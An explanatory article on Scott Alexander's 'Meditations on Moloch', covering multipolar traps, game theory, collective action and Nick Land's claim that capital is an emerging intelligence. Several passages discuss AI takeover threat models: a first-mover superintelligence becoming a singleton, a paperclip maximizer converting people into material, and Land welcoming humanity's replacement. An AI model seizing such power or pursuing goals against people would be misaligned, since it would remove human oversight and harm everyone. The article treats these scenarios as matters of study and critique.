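# Moloch and multipolar traps: competition, coordination and the reply to Nick Land's view of capital as an intelligence

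## Where the idea comes from and the concepts it needs

In writing about artificial intelligence and about why societies fail to cooperate, Moloch is a name for the processes by which competition pushes people, firms or states to give up something they all value, until all of them are worse off. Such a situation is called a multipolar trap. Companies are in one if each would like to pay better wages but would lose customers to cheaper rivals if it did. So are countries that would all prefer to spend less on weapons. Both terms became widely used through Scott Alexander's long essay *Meditations on Moloch*, which he posted on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 30 July 2014.

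Scott Siskind, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area, writes under his first and middle names, Scott Alexander. He started the blog in February 2013 and wrote there about medicine, philosophy, politics and the future. Since 2021 he has continued it as Astral Codex Ten. Many of his readers belonged to the rationalist community, a loose movement with roots in the website LessWrong, whose members care about clear reasoning and are unusually concerned about the dangers of AI. That setting explains some of the essay's oddness. Alexander assumed that machines far cleverer than people were a serious prospect, and he wrote partly as a social theorist and partly as a prophet, with lines of poetry between the arguments.

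### Ginsberg, Bostrom and Land

An online comparison shows two versions of the essay's opening, both dated 30 July 2014. In what looks like the earlier version, Alexander begins with his reading for the month: *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Allen Ginsberg's poem about Moloch, and "On Gnon" by Nick Land. He remarks that if you read three unrelated things at the same time, they start to seem like parts of one elephant. It is unclear who made the comparison or which copies they used, but the list is believable because Alexander quotes Ginsberg throughout the essay and discusses both Bostrom and Land by name.

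Alexander's title comes from Ginsberg's "Howl", a long poem of 1955. In the Hebrew Bible, Moloch is a god to whom parents sacrifice their children by fire. Ginsberg begins the poem by mourning the best minds of his generation. In Part II he asks what destroyed them and repeatedly answers "Moloch", each time giving it a new attribute, such as machinery for a mind, running money for blood or armies for fingers. Commentators have often read Moloch as capitalism. Alexander thinks capitalism is a big part of it but doesn't fit some of the lines, and he sees a wider question in the poem. If everyone hates the way things are, who keeps them that way? He answers that nobody does. He personifies the system because doing so makes it obvious how unlike a person it is.

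Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was new that summer. Brundage (2015), reviewing it for the journal *Futures* in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, described the book's subject as the future of AI and related technologies and the risks they may pose to human civilization. Alexander took from the book a picture of where competition might lead once machines can outthink people, and a possible way out, a single machine powerful enough to end the competition. Several of the terms defined below are Bostrom's.

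"Gnon" is an abbreviation of "Nature or Nature's God", spelled backwards. Land uses the word for reality considered as a judge that rewards and punishes regardless of what anybody wishes. The "or" lets a believer and an atheist use the same word without settling who is behind the judgments. Land's post "The Cult of Gnon" (2013) describes Gnon as "no less than reality, whatever else is believed", a line that niplav (2019) reproduces in *Rationalist Gods*, a catalogue of such invented deities. Land drew political lessons from this. As Alexander reports them, a society that spends its resources on people who could not survive unaided defies natural law, and the penalty is decline. Land was by then a leading writer of neoreaction, a movement that rejects democracy and equality, and Alexander had published a long rebuttal of it in 2013. Their quarrel over Moloch therefore had a history, though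 this time its subject was much larger than forms of government.

### Land's claim about capital

Land, an English philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, has long rejected the view that capitalism is a tool people use to get what they want. He describes a feedback loop between commerce and industry: trade brings in profit, profit pays for machines, and the machines produce more to trade, leaving more to invest in each round. Unlike a thermostat, which pulls a room back towards a set temperature, this loop has no set point and amplifies its own growth. Land thinks that as the loop tightens, it runs more by itself and depends less on human purposes. He puts the conclusion most briefly in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, published in 2017, after Alexander's essay: "It grows in order to grow." He adds that mankind is the "temporary host" of the process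 and not its master.

Four months before the essay appeared, Land (2014), in *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, told a conference that the identity in his title, meaning that the two tend towards the same end, was the only question that had guided him for twenty years. As grounds for calling capital an intelligence, he pointed to economists who describe markets as unplanned order, and to researchers who had got organised behaviour from randomly wired circuits or very simple robot parts joined together. d'Ancona, in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, finds the idea already in "Machinic Desire", a 1993 essay in which Land described the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence. In the fuller quotation that Triple Ampersand (2025) prints, the invader has to assemble itself from the resources of its enemy, humanity.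 On this view, people supply the labour, inventions and appetites from which capital builds a mind that will not need them. Williams (2013), in *Escape Velocities*, summarised the implication that even humans can eventually be discarded as a drag on a planetary intelligence under construction, a prospect Land welcomes.

A critic can set aside the talk of invaders from the future, since the feedback argument works without it. Alexander agrees that unplanned processes can produce order and can use people up while doing so, which is a fairly ordinary observation about markets and evolution. The claim a critic has to answer is that such a process amounts to an intelligence with an end of its own, and resemblances between markets, circuits and robots do not establish that. Wark (2017) points out in *On Nick Land* that the picture is odd, because capital is the only agent left in it and it accelerates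 extinction. Alexander sees blind competition rather than an agent, and he wants people to stop it before it destroys everything they care about.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Blind competition can still look purposeful, because it can move everyone steadily towards a result that no one wants. The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest model of how that happens. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker turned it into a story about two suspects. It is the first example in Alexander's list of traps.

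The police hold two partners in crime in separate cells. Each can stay silent or testify against the other, and neither can find out what the other is doing. The table shows how many years each would spend in prison for each pair of choices, with prisoner A's sentence first.

| | B stays silent | B testifies |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | A: 1, B: 1 | A: 3, B: 0 |
| **A testifies** | A: 0, B: 3 | A: 2, B: 2 |

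Suppose A cares only about A's own sentence. If B stays silent, A gets one year for silence and none for testifying. If B testifies, A gets three years for silence and two for testifying. So A does better by testifying whatever B does, and since the table is symmetrical, the same is true for B. Both therefore testify and serve two years each, although they would have served only one year each if both had stayed silent.

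An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own. It is also called a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash. The lower right cell is an equilibrium because a prisoner who switched to silence while the other still testified would serve three years instead of two. The upper left cell is not, because either prisoner could go from one year to none by testifying. An equilibrium can be good, as when everyone drives on the same side of the road. The prisoners' equilibrium is bad because another cell in the table is better for both of them, and neither can reach it alone.

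"Worse for everyone" is a stricter test than "worse in total". If A stays silent and B testifies, they serve three years between them, compared with two if both had stayed silent, but B goes free and is better off. Both are worse off than under mutual silence only when both testify. Even then, "everyone" covers only the players in the table. The prosecutor benefits from two convictions, and shoppers may benefit from a price war that ruins the shops, so it helps to ask whom the table leaves out before calling a situation a trap.

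The particular numbers matter little. Any game has this structure if each player ranks the four results in the same order:

*T > R > P > S*

*T* is the payoff for defecting while the other player cooperates (here, testifying while the other stays silent), *R* is the payoff when both cooperate, *P* is the payoff when both defect, and *S* is the payoff for cooperating while the other defects. Defecting is always the better reply because *T* is greater than *R* and *P* is greater than *S*. But if both players defect, each ends up worse off than if both had cooperated, because *R* is greater than *P*.

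Good intentions or a clearer view of the problem may therefore not help much. Both prisoners can understand the table and still testify, if neither has a reason to trust the other and each cares only about his own sentence. Changing the payoffs does help, and Alexander's example is a mob boss who threatens to shoot any prisoner who testifies. A lighter penalty would also work, as long as a prisoner minds it more than one extra year in prison, because silence is then the better choice whatever the other prisoner does. The prisoners might even be glad of the threat, since it gets them out in one year instead of two. The boss can do this because he stands outside the game and has the power to punish both players. Who could do the same for rival states, or for the whole world, is a much harder question, and discussing it requires the terms Alexander borrowed from Bostrom.

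### Superintelligence, singletons and goals

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, including planning, persuasion and scientific research. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what people intend or value, and the term also covers research on how to do this. The definition doesn't specify which people, so an AI could be perfectly aligned with one company or one dictator, but Alexander's hopes depend on an AI that shares human values in a broad sense.

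A singleton, in Bostrom's usage, is a world order with one highest decision-making agency that can prevent threats to its own rule. It could be a superintelligence or, in principle, a world government or a dictatorship with good enough technology, and it need not be kind. Bostrom thought an AI might become a singleton by being first. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (4)* (2014), a commentary dated the day after Alexander's essay, calls this the first mover thesis, that the first superintelligence in the world could obtain a decisive advantage over all others. If that is right, a singleton could arise without anyone negotiating it. Alexander's remedy for Moloch relies on this possibility, which is one reason the remedy is so contested.

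The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. In the standard example, a brilliant machine wants only to make as many paperclips as it can. It understands human ethics as well as any philosopher does, but this understanding doesn't change what it wants. The thesis concerns what is possible and leaves open which goals real AI systems are likely to have. If it holds, a singleton's intelligence doesn't guarantee its goodness, and people would have to solve alignment before handing over power. Land rejects the thesis, and Alexander believes that this is where Land went wrong.

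### Where "multipolar trap" comes from

"Multipolar" comes from international relations, where it describes a world with several great powers instead of one or two. Bostrom applied the word to AI. One chapter of *Superintelligence* covers multipolar scenarios, futures in which no singleton forms after advanced machines arrive and several powerful agents continue to share the world.

Alexander seems to have coined the phrase "multipolar trap" himself. He introduces it in the essay as a label for his examples, without defining it or crediting anyone. He was reading Bostrom's book that same month, so he most likely built the phrase on Bostrom's adjective "multipolar", though he doesn't say where it came from.

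Alexander uses "multipolar" more broadly than Bostrom, whose multipolar outcomes lie in the future and involve powerful agents. Alexander's examples of traps include a thousand fish farms around one lake, a colony of rats on an island, and parents bidding for houses near good schools. None of these needs any AI, and the "poles" can be weak, as long as there are several of them and nobody has the power to change the payoffs for them all. A multipolar world also need not be a trap, since several superintelligent powers might keep the peace by treaty. But Alexander worried that better technology would keep giving competitors new things to sacrifice, turning a multipolar future into the worst trap of all.

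## The argument of "Meditations on Moloch"

Alexander introduces his question of who keeps a hated system going with a joke from the *Principia Discordia*, the comic scripture of a parody religion. A man complains to the goddess of chaos that people everywhere hurt and rob one another. She asks what is wrong with that, if it's what they want to do. He replies that nobody wants it and everybody hates it, and she tells him that they should stop. Alexander explains that people don't stop because stopping helps only if enough others stop too. He even imagines a country whose citizens torture themselves every day under rules that all of them hate. Throughout his examples, he contrasts a "god's-eye view", from which the better arrangement is obvious, with the view of someone inside the system, who can control only their own actions.

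It is easy to lose the argument among the poems. In what looks like the earlier version of his opening, Alexander warned readers to expect weird literary criticism and fringe futurology, and one reader of Alexander on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, came away "a bit confused". Without the gods, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

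1. People mostly do what their incentives reward, so a society can keep an arrangement that its members would gladly abandon.
2. When people compete for something, and one of them can get more of it by giving up some other value, the rest must give up that value too or lose.
3. Four restraints have so far kept this process from destroying everything people value: excess resources, physical limits, competition that serves human values, and coordination.
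4. Technology creates new chances to trade values for advantage, and it will weaken all four restraints.
5. So competition will eventually destroy everything people value, unless something stops it.
6. No competitor can stop it alone, and a society that withdraws from the competition will lose to those that stay in.
7. A superintelligence could become powerful enough to suppress all competition, and if it shared human values it would protect them.

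Conclusion: people should try to put such a superintelligence in charge.

### The general principle

Suppose cyclists who are all about equally good race for prizes, and a drug appears that makes them faster but damages their hearts. The first rider to take it wins more often. The others then take it or stop winning, and those who refuse eventually leave the sport. Once every remaining rider takes the drug, they are about as equal as before, but their hearts are worse.

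In Alexander's general account, competitors for some good X get a chance to gain more of it by sacrificing another value. Those who take the chance prosper, and those who don't die out. Everyone's relative standing ends up about where it began, but everyone is worse off in absolute terms. The process then repeats with other values until people can find no way to make things worse.

"Meditations on Moloch" gives fourteen examples of multipolar traps and divides them by how hard the parties compete. In the first ten, the competition is intense enough to ruin anyone who holds out. They are the prisoner's dilemma, the dollar auction (in which bidders can end up paying ten dollars for one), fish farms polluting a shared lake, rats overrunning an island, capitalism, families taking second jobs to outbid each other for houses, the spread of agriculture, arms races, cancer, and governments undercutting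 each other on tax and regulation. The other four are education, science, government corruption and the US Congress. In these, an outside force, usually social stigma, limits the competition. The system still works tolerably well, but nobody inside it can improve it, and it keeps wasting resources for no reason.

These examples don't all share the one principle that Alexander claims unites them. Jonah Wilberg, who defends the essay in *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas*, points out that the principle doesn't even describe the first example. Two prisoners who testify against each other haven't learned to be more competitive, neither of them dies out, and the story ends after one round instead of getting steadily worse. Wilberg thinks the rats, the firms and the cancer cells are the core cases, because in each the less scrupulous multiply and replace the rest.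 The four examples of weak competition don't fit the principle either. For instance, a scientist who wants stricter statistics may lose some striking results by adopting them alone, but usually everyone keeps the old methods, and the field doesn't lose any value it once had.

The essay makes at least two claims. The first is that people can get stuck in an arrangement they would all like to leave, and the second is that competition keeps stripping values away. Ordinary politics provides plenty of evidence for the first claim, but only the second leads towards the catastrophe in the later steps of the argument, and a long list of stuck institutions does little to support it.

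### The river and Las Vegas

Alexander thinks designing a better world is the easy part. He proposes a few utopias: a government that stops paying corporate welfare, a world in which every country halves its military, hospitals whose record systems can share data. Hardly anyone would object to them, yet they haven't happened. He argues that this is because nobody designed the present system. He thinks you can predict a civilization's institutions by assuming that people obey incentives, just as you can predict a river's course from the terrain by assuming that water obeys gravity. People can change incentives, as they can dig canals, but they do so only when they have an incentive to.

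Alexander's example is Las Vegas. Looking out from the top of a tall building there at night, he thought it glorious that people could create such a thing and shameful that they had. He could think of no philosophy under which anyone should build a giant indoor replica of Rome, with albino tigers, in a desert. He traces the city to a quirk in the brain's reward system that makes losing bets feel attractive, to gambling laws that differ from place to place, and to people's tendency to gather where they expect others to gather. He argues that these conditions had already set the outline of the casino, and the entrepreneur only had to build it.

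The casino example illustrates well how incentives can produce something that nobody would have planned, but it is a poor example of a multipolar trap. The owners of a profitable casino are not worse off for having built it, and many visitors go home content with what they spent. Some gamblers do ruin themselves, but a business that profits from other people's weaknesses is different from a contest in which every competitor loses.

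The river image also assumes that people follow incentives about as reliably as water runs downhill. The hosts of the philosophy and psychology podcast Very Bad Wizards ask in their episode notes whether Alexander's view of human nature ignores Joe Henrich and Robert Frank. Henrich, an anthropologist, studies how shared norms let large groups of strangers cooperate, and Frank, an economist, has argued that emotions such as guilt help people keep promises they would profit from breaking. Alexander does count traditions, friendships and religions among the things that keep people out of traps, but he treats them as outside forces that alter a person's incentives. If norms also change what people want, those incentives are much less fixed than the river image suggests.

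### Four restraints, and what technology does to them

Alexander later uses the river again, as an image of time. He takes literally another Discordian joke, that time flows like a river and therefore downhill, and asks why humanity hasn't yet reached the sea, where competition would have used up every other value. He gives three "bad" reasons and one good one. Wilberg reads "bad" as "temporary", which fits the argument that follows.

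The first bad reason is excess resources. When a whale carcass sinks to the ocean floor, animals that normally live on almost nothing have more than they can eat, until they multiply and finish it. Alexander thinks people now live in a similar period of plenty, which the economist Robin Hanson calls the dream time. He thinks this surplus lets them pursue art and philosophy without losing out to rivals who care only about winning. Technology created much of the surplus but could also end it. If minds can run as software, they can copy themselves far faster than parents can raise children, and the copies will soon use up whatever there is.

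Physical limits also keep competition from becoming as cruel as it could be. A slave owner who denies his slaves food and sleep gets less work out of them, so at some point further cruelty reduces his profit. A religious sect that wants to outbreed everyone else has to wait nine months for each baby and then raise it. Alexander expects stimulants, tracking devices and finally robots to remove the limit on cruelty, and copying to remove the limit on breeding.

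Alexander calls competition that serves human values "utility maximization". Firms win partly by pleasing customers and attracting workers, and politicians win partly by pleasing voters. He credits this with much of the success of capitalist democracies, but he thinks it is fragile because firms and politicians serve people only as far as they need them. A coffee plantation that can pick its crop more cheaply with robots no longer has a reason to care about its pickers. Once machines do every job better, most people can't sell their labour and so have no money to spend. Democracy weakens as research into persuasion makes it easier to win votes without doing voters any good.

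That leaves coordination, which Alexander reduces to agreements plus a means of enforcing them. Governments have both, as do schools that punish cheating and students who shun cheats. But the enforcers compete too, for jobs, votes and status, so a government that frees companies from one trap can fall into another. Technology might help, and Alexander admits that the internet lets people find each other and organise. He fears, however, that people will build markets no government can trace or shut down. He adds that once a superintelligence holds most of the world's power, nobody else's agreements will matter.

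This last part of the argument has the least support. The point about superintelligence concerns one dominant machine and leaves open whether rival states or companies could reach an agreement before anyone builds it. Alexander lists ways technology could defeat coordination, but his whole forecast depends on whether these will grow faster than the ways it could help, which he never estimates.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith summarizes the reasoning behind the forecast in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (artificial general intelligence). Competition rewards power, and power has no built-in connection with goodness, so whoever sacrifices goodness for power becomes more likely to win. Carlsmith takes the worry seriously but thinks that assessing it requires answers to several empirical questions: how uncompetitive goodness is even in the long run, how much coordination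 to expect from minds cleverer than human ones, and where the actual economy would go if people left it alone. The forecast that every value will go requires that sacrificing a value always gives a competitive advantage, but Alexander's examples can only show that it sometimes does.

### Two ways to reach the sea

Alexander thinks incentives will lead to one of two outcomes unless people make an extraordinary effort to change course. One is the outcome feared by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who founded LessWrong. A superintelligence ends up with an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, because its builders didn't know how to give it a better one, and it converts everything, including people, into material for that goal.

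The other nightmare comes from Hanson, though he doesn't regard it as one. Engineers scan human brains and run them as software, and the resulting minds compete for work while copying and editing themselves. A copy that removes its love of music to work longer has an edge over one that keeps it. Alexander follows the process until the workers have given up art, love and curiosity, then turns to Bostrom, who considers whether even consciousness might be a competitive disadvantage. Such an economy could be extremely productive with nobody in it to enjoy anything, which Bostrom calls a Disneyland with no children.

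Alexander calls the paperclip ending the ultimate trap, and Wilberg treats it and Hanson's future as the same final state, in which one measure of success has driven out every other value. The two look alike from a human point of view, but their causes differ. The paperclip ending doesn't require competition, because a single laboratory with no rivals and unlimited patience could still build a machine with the wrong goal. Competition could make that more likely by hurrying the builders. Only Hanson's future follows directly from the principle about trading values for advantage, and it arises when several parties keep competing instead of one winning.

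Alexander considers a proposal by the neoreactionary writer Warg Franklin for a society to leave the competition by becoming a walled garden, a well-ordered state that would keep markets, war, evolution and the spread of ideas under control. He admires the proposal but thinks it would fail. Other societies would go on competing, and the garden would have to match them, spend more and more on its walls, or fall to their armies, their cheaper goods or their runaway technology. He also replies to people who welcome a higher intelligence in humanity's place. Bostrom had suggested that even they could set aside one galaxy for human beings out of all the galaxies such an intelligence might use. Alexander answers that competition won't leave even that, just as cancer cells don't spare the lungs even though the body needs oxygen.

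The notes from Very Bad Wizards express some dismay that Alexander turns at the end to transhumanism, the aim of using technology to take people beyond their present biological limits. His premises leave him few alternatives. If every competitor is trapped in the competition and withdrawal fails, the only remaining hope is a power with no competitors, which he calls a Gardener. A reader who dislikes that conclusion has to reject an earlier claim, probably the one that technology will defeat ordinary coordination.

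Earlier in the essay, Alexander had been more cautious. He described a tradeoff in which perfect central control risks producing a Stalin, while having no central authority leaves people in every trap, and he admitted that the problem was really hard. Carlsmith observes that by the end Alexander seems willing to accept the risk of a Stalin in exchange for central control.

### Does it help to call it Moloch?

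The seven steps don't require a god. Alexander added one to show how unlike a person the system is. The device seems to work by inviting readers to look for the villain's plan. When they find none, they better understand how much harm can happen without one. Another of Alexander's readers on the Effective Altruism Forum said that the name had fundamentally changed how they saw the world, because so much of what is wrong with it turned out to be nobody's fault.

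Richard Ngo answers with a parody, *Meditations on Mot*, written as a dialogue between two friends. Carl blames most human suffering, including every uncured disease, on Mot, a Canaanite god of death who stands for the lack of technology. He also blames Mot for the absence of flying cars. Allen objects that no single force holds technology back, because people start without it and inventing things is hard. Carl agrees, and asks why the same objection doesn't apply to Moloch, since people also start without coordination, and trust, law and fair institutions are hard to invent. He suggests that the limited liability company did as much for prosperity as the steam engine, and its late arrival can be explained without a demon.

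Ngo's character would keep Moloch as a rallying cry, and agrees that blaming an abstraction is better than blaming each other. But he rejects Moloch as an explanation of why the world is the way it is. He argues that thinking of Moloch as an enemy encourages people to look for a single decisive blow, because an enemy can be killed. He also objects to Alexander's picture of coordination as a garden with one gardener, because it equates coordination with centralising power. In his view, real coordination takes patient work on standards, trust and competing interests, along with safeguards against anyone who would hijack the result. He notes that fascists and communists also came to power by praising cooperation.

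Carl then looks at Las Vegas again and sees thousands of employees who do more than the minimum, a legal system that lets one major city permit what most others ban, and rules that stop casinos from using many nastier ways to take a tourist's money. This is a useful corrective, but it proves less than he wants. A reader replying to *Meditations on Mot* points out that coordination can mean that people's actions fit together or that people reach a result that serves them well. Las Vegas has plenty of the first kind, but that doesn't settle whether it has the second. Against the parallel with Mot, the same reader also makes the good point that what technology a society builds depends partly on how it coordinates, so failures of coordination often come first.

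Wilberg tries to restore Moloch's role as a cause by identifying it with a mathematical model. In the model, members of a large population meet in random pairs, play the prisoner's dilemma, and leave more offspring the better they do. Defectors always do better than cooperators, so the cooperators' share of the population falls towards zero. Wilberg compares this steady decline to the effect of a physical force, and thinks a process so general is a natural candidate for a god.

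The defence gives Moloch a precise meaning, but only by setting aside many of Alexander's own examples, including the first on his list. It also makes the decline depend on the rules of the model. When a commenter objected that repeated encounters can rescue cooperation, Wilberg agreed and added that it also matters who meets whom. A tendency that disappears when neighbours remember each other is worth studying, but it is hardly a universal force. Anyone who blames Moloch for a particular failure still has to find out who competes, for what, and under which rules.

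Calling a problem Moloch can also hide the people who benefit from it. *"Moloch's bargain"?*, a post on the University of Pennsylvania linguistics blog Language Log, traces Ginsberg's image back to Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis*. In the film, the son of the city's master sees a great machine as Moloch swallowing its workers, while his father lives very well from their labour. Alexander's Moloch has no such master. That fits an arms race, but it fits corporate welfare much less well, since some companies receive the money and lobby to keep it. The claim that "everybody hates it" therefore has to be checked in each case. The name can also obscure existing remedies. Economists had long studied externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction, and had proposed taxes and property rights to deal with them. Someone who learns about pollution only as the work of Moloch may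 conclude that only something far more drastic would help.

Alexander doesn't always keep to his own warning that there is nobody there. He calls competition and optimization blind, idiotic processes, and in the same sentence writes that they "fully intend" to deny people even one galaxy. He also writes that the current rulers of the universe want humanity dead. This language is partly a joke and partly poetry, but it makes a set of tendencies that might be slowed, redirected or outgrown sound like a will that only a greater will can defeat.

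Alexander then introduces a friendly god of his own, Elua, whose name comes from a series of fantasy novels. Elua stands for love, art and everything soft and fragile, and has somehow survived while his enemies keep meeting with unfortunate accidents. Carlsmith notices that this fits poorly with the rest of the essay, because if goodness is merely one goal among many, with no special power, it is unclear why it should be so lucky. Alexander writes that no one knows exactly how Elua is still here, although the four restraints he describes were an attempt to explain it.

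## Collective action failure: when each party's best choice harms all

The prisoners' bad equilibrium is a collective action failure, an outcome that no party can escape alone even though every party would prefer another available one. Alexander's fullest example is a lake with a thousand fish farms. He copied it into "Meditations on Moloch" from *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, an older piece against dogmatic libertarianism that he reposted in 2017. He gave exact numbers, so readers can check how the trap works and what would end it.

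### The fish farms

In clean water, each of the thousand farms on the lake earns $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1, including its own, so when they all pollute, nobody earns anything. Someone then invents a filter that removes a farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. Every farm installs one and earns $700. But a farmer called Steve gets tired of paying, switches off his filter and earns $999, while everyone else drops to $699. Before long the others copy him.

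If *k* farms are running without filters, monthly earnings are:

- unfiltered farm: 1000 − *k*
- filtered farm: 700 − *k*

A farm that switches off its filter gains slightly less than the $300 difference, because it adds one to *k* and pollutes its own water too. Suppose *m* of the other farms are polluting. A farm earns 700 − *m* if it filters and 1000 − (*m* + 1), or 999 − *m*, if it doesn't. It therefore earns $299 more by not filtering, however many of the other farms filter.

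| Farms without filters | Each unfiltered farm earns | Each filtered farm earns | Whole lake earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 | $700,000 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 | $699,300 |
| 300 | $700 | $400 | $490,000 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 | $420,000 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – | $0 |

Once 300 farms have switched off their filters, a polluter earns $700, the same as every farm earned at the start. After that, even the polluters are worse off than before Steve's decision. No farm can fix this alone. In the last row of the table, a farm that switched its filter back on would pay $300 to recover $1 and end the month $299 in debt, so that row is an equilibrium. The first row is not, because any farm can gain $299 by switching off its filter. Each farm that does so costs the other 999 farms a total of $999, so the farms' combined income falls by $700 every time.

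The Nintil blogger, who answered the essay example by example, thinks that Alexander's pessimism comes from treating people as 100% selfish and that assuming 95% would be enough to change the conclusion. Suppose that means a farmer minds a neighbour's lost dollar as much as five lost cents of his own. His filter saves the neighbours $999, which he values at about $50. That would justify a much cheaper filter, but this one costs him $300. He would have to value their dollars at about 30 cents each before he bought it.

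### Keeping the filters running

In Alexander's example, the most profitable solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten anyone who doesn't filter. If he fines polluters *F* and *m* other farms pollute, polluting brings in 999 − *m* − *F* and filtering brings in 700 − *m*, so any fine above $299 makes filtering the better choice whatever the others do. The fine can be far smaller than the damage because it only has to exceed what a farm gains by polluting. If polluters are sure to be caught, no farm pollutes and nobody pays the fine. If inspectors catch only one polluter in ten, the fine has to exceed $2,990.

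Nothing in this example limits the king, who could take $600 a month from every farm and still leave each one better off than it was on the polluted lake. The king also has to know what to forbid. Alexander's real-world case is the collapse of the northern cod fishery off Canada, which he blames on resistance to strict quotas. Canada did set catch limits in the years before the collapse, but it set them too high, partly because officials overestimated the number of fish.

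A binding agreement can work too, even if many farms stay out of it. Suppose *g* farms commit themselves to filtering and the other 1000 − *g* pollute. Each member of the group earns:

700 − (1000 − *g*) = *g* − 300

Members of any filtering group of more than 300 farms therefore earn more than they would if every farm polluted. With 301 members each earns $1, and with 600 each earns $300. Outsiders earn *g*, which is always $300 more than members earn. In Alexander's story, every farm except Mike's signs a Filter Pact, and the pact falls apart. Mike's pollution costs the others only $1 a month each, but the pact fails because the signers are free to leave when they see what he earns. If a court could enforce the pact, the other 999 farms would each continue to earn $699.

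Getting farms to sign is the hard part, since each would rather stay out as long as enough others join. The farms could write a contract that takes effect only if all thousand sign, so that a farm that refuses gets nothing instead of $700. But the economist Mancur Olson pointed out in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that requiring everybody's consent lets any member hold out for a bribe, and because all of them can try this, they will probably never reach a deal.

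Dividing the lake into private plots doesn't help, because waste drifts across the boundaries, which is why Alexander chose fish farming as his example. Putting the whole lake under one owner would help, because that owner would save $300 by switching off a filter but lose $1,000 in fish. Nintil points out that rivals do sometimes merge instead of fighting to the end, as PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com did in 2000 after months of hundred-hour weeks. But a merger can be bad for customers, and people who buy fish might prefer a thousand sellers to one.

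The farms may also manage without a ruler or a contract if they expect to be neighbours for a long time. Suppose everyone filters until somebody cheats, and then everyone stops for good. Let *d* be the value today of a dollar that arrives next month. A farm that always filters gets 700 + 700*d* + 700*d*² and so on, which adds up to 700/(1 − *d*). A farm that cheats gets 999 once and nothing afterwards. Filtering is at least as good when:

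700/(1 − *d*) ≥ 999, so *d* ≥ 299/999 ≈ 0.30

Almost any business values next month's income at more than 30% of this month's, unless it expects to close. But the calculation also assumes that everyone notices a single cheat, who costs each neighbour one dollar in seven hundred. A bad week for the fish could hide that loss, and a filter that broke by accident could end cooperation forever. The punishment is also disproportionate, since 999 farms would each give up $699 a month in response to a loss of $1. They might well forgive the cheat, but if everyone expects forgiveness, more farms will cheat. Nintil argues that most social dilemmas are repeated and that cooperation is the equilibrium in them, especially for clever people. But universal pollution is also an equilibrium in the repeated game, because a farm that expects nobody else to filter still loses $299 every month by filtering.

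### Olson on the size of groups

With fewer farms on the lake, no authority might have been needed to make them filter their waste. If one farm's waste still did $1,000 of total damage a month but only three farms shared the lake, each would bear $333 of the harm it caused. That is more than a filter costs, so each would install one out of self-interest. With four farms, each would bear only $250, which is less than a filter costs, so none would install one on its own.

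Olson built a general theory on this effect. He argued that people who pursue their private interests won't necessarily act together to pursue a shared one, contrary to what political scientists commonly assumed. Farmers who would all profit from a tariff need somebody to lobby for it, but the tariff raises the prices every farmer receives, including those who gave nothing to the campaign. Olson called such a benefit a collective good, meaning that if one member of a group has it, nobody can feasibly keep it from the rest. In a large group, each member gets a small share of what his own effort achieves, a few members are unlikely to gain enough to pay for the good on everyone's behalf, and organising is expensive.

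He called a group *privileged* if at least one member gains enough from the collective good to pay for all of it alone, as any farm would on the three-farm lake. In an *intermediate* group, no member gains that much, but the group is small enough that someone would notice if a member didn't help. In a *latent* group, there are so many members that no one would notice. Olson thought a latent group would do nothing unless its members faced a selective incentive, a reward or punishment that depends on what each person does. The incentive has to be worth more to a member than their share of the cost, which is the same condition as for the $299 fine. He used taxation as a test. Despite patriotism, a shared culture and an obvious need for law and order, no major modern state has been able to fund itself through voluntary contributions.

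Alexander's imaginary boycott in the FAQ has the same structure. A company with a million customers, each spending $100 a year, does something appalling that brings in an extra $10 million. A customer who leaves pays a rival $50 more for the same goods and costs the company $100 of its $100 million in annual sales. More than 100,000 customers would have to leave before the company lost money overall, and a customer who is sure that enough others will leave can stay and save the $50.

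One large member may gain enough to contribute even if the small members don't. An owner with more than 300 of the thousand farms gets back over $300 each month from every filter on his own farms, so he runs them all without needing anyone else's agreement. The small farms still pollute but benefit from the cleaner water. Olson called this a surprising tendency for the small to exploit the great.

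The evidence that small groups do better is less clear. Olson cited research at a large bank, where subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that didn't averaged 14. But the bank's secretary explained that it deliberately kept committees small when it wanted action, so the figures reflect that policy as much as any effect of size. The sociologist Pamela Oliver argued that where Olson's theory conflicts with research on groups, the theory is probably at fault, since larger groups have more resources and more people who might contribute. On Alexander's lake, each polluter costs every farm $1 regardless of the number of farms, so adding farms leaves the gain from not filtering at $299 and makes each filter more valuable to the group. Size is harmful in Olson's sense when it reduces each contributor's return or hides who contributed. Congleton (2015), in *The Logic of Collective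 Action and beyond*, adds that politics, technology and culture also affect which groups can act.

According to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, Olson's claim soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Ostrom spent much of her career studying communities that contradict the claim. The name doesn't fairly describe what Olson said about small groups.

### Hardin's pasture

The biologist Garrett Hardin gave the most famous illustration of this problem in "The Tragedy of the Commons", a 1968 article in *Science*. Herdsmen share a pasture that is open to all. Each would keep everything an extra animal earned but share the damage from overgrazing with the others, so they all keep adding animals until the grass is gone. Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons* traces the idea to the Oxford economist William Forster Lloyd, who asked in 1832, "Why are the cattle on a common so puny and stunted?"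 In Lloyd's account, an extra cow harms nobody until the pasture is carrying all the animals it can feed.

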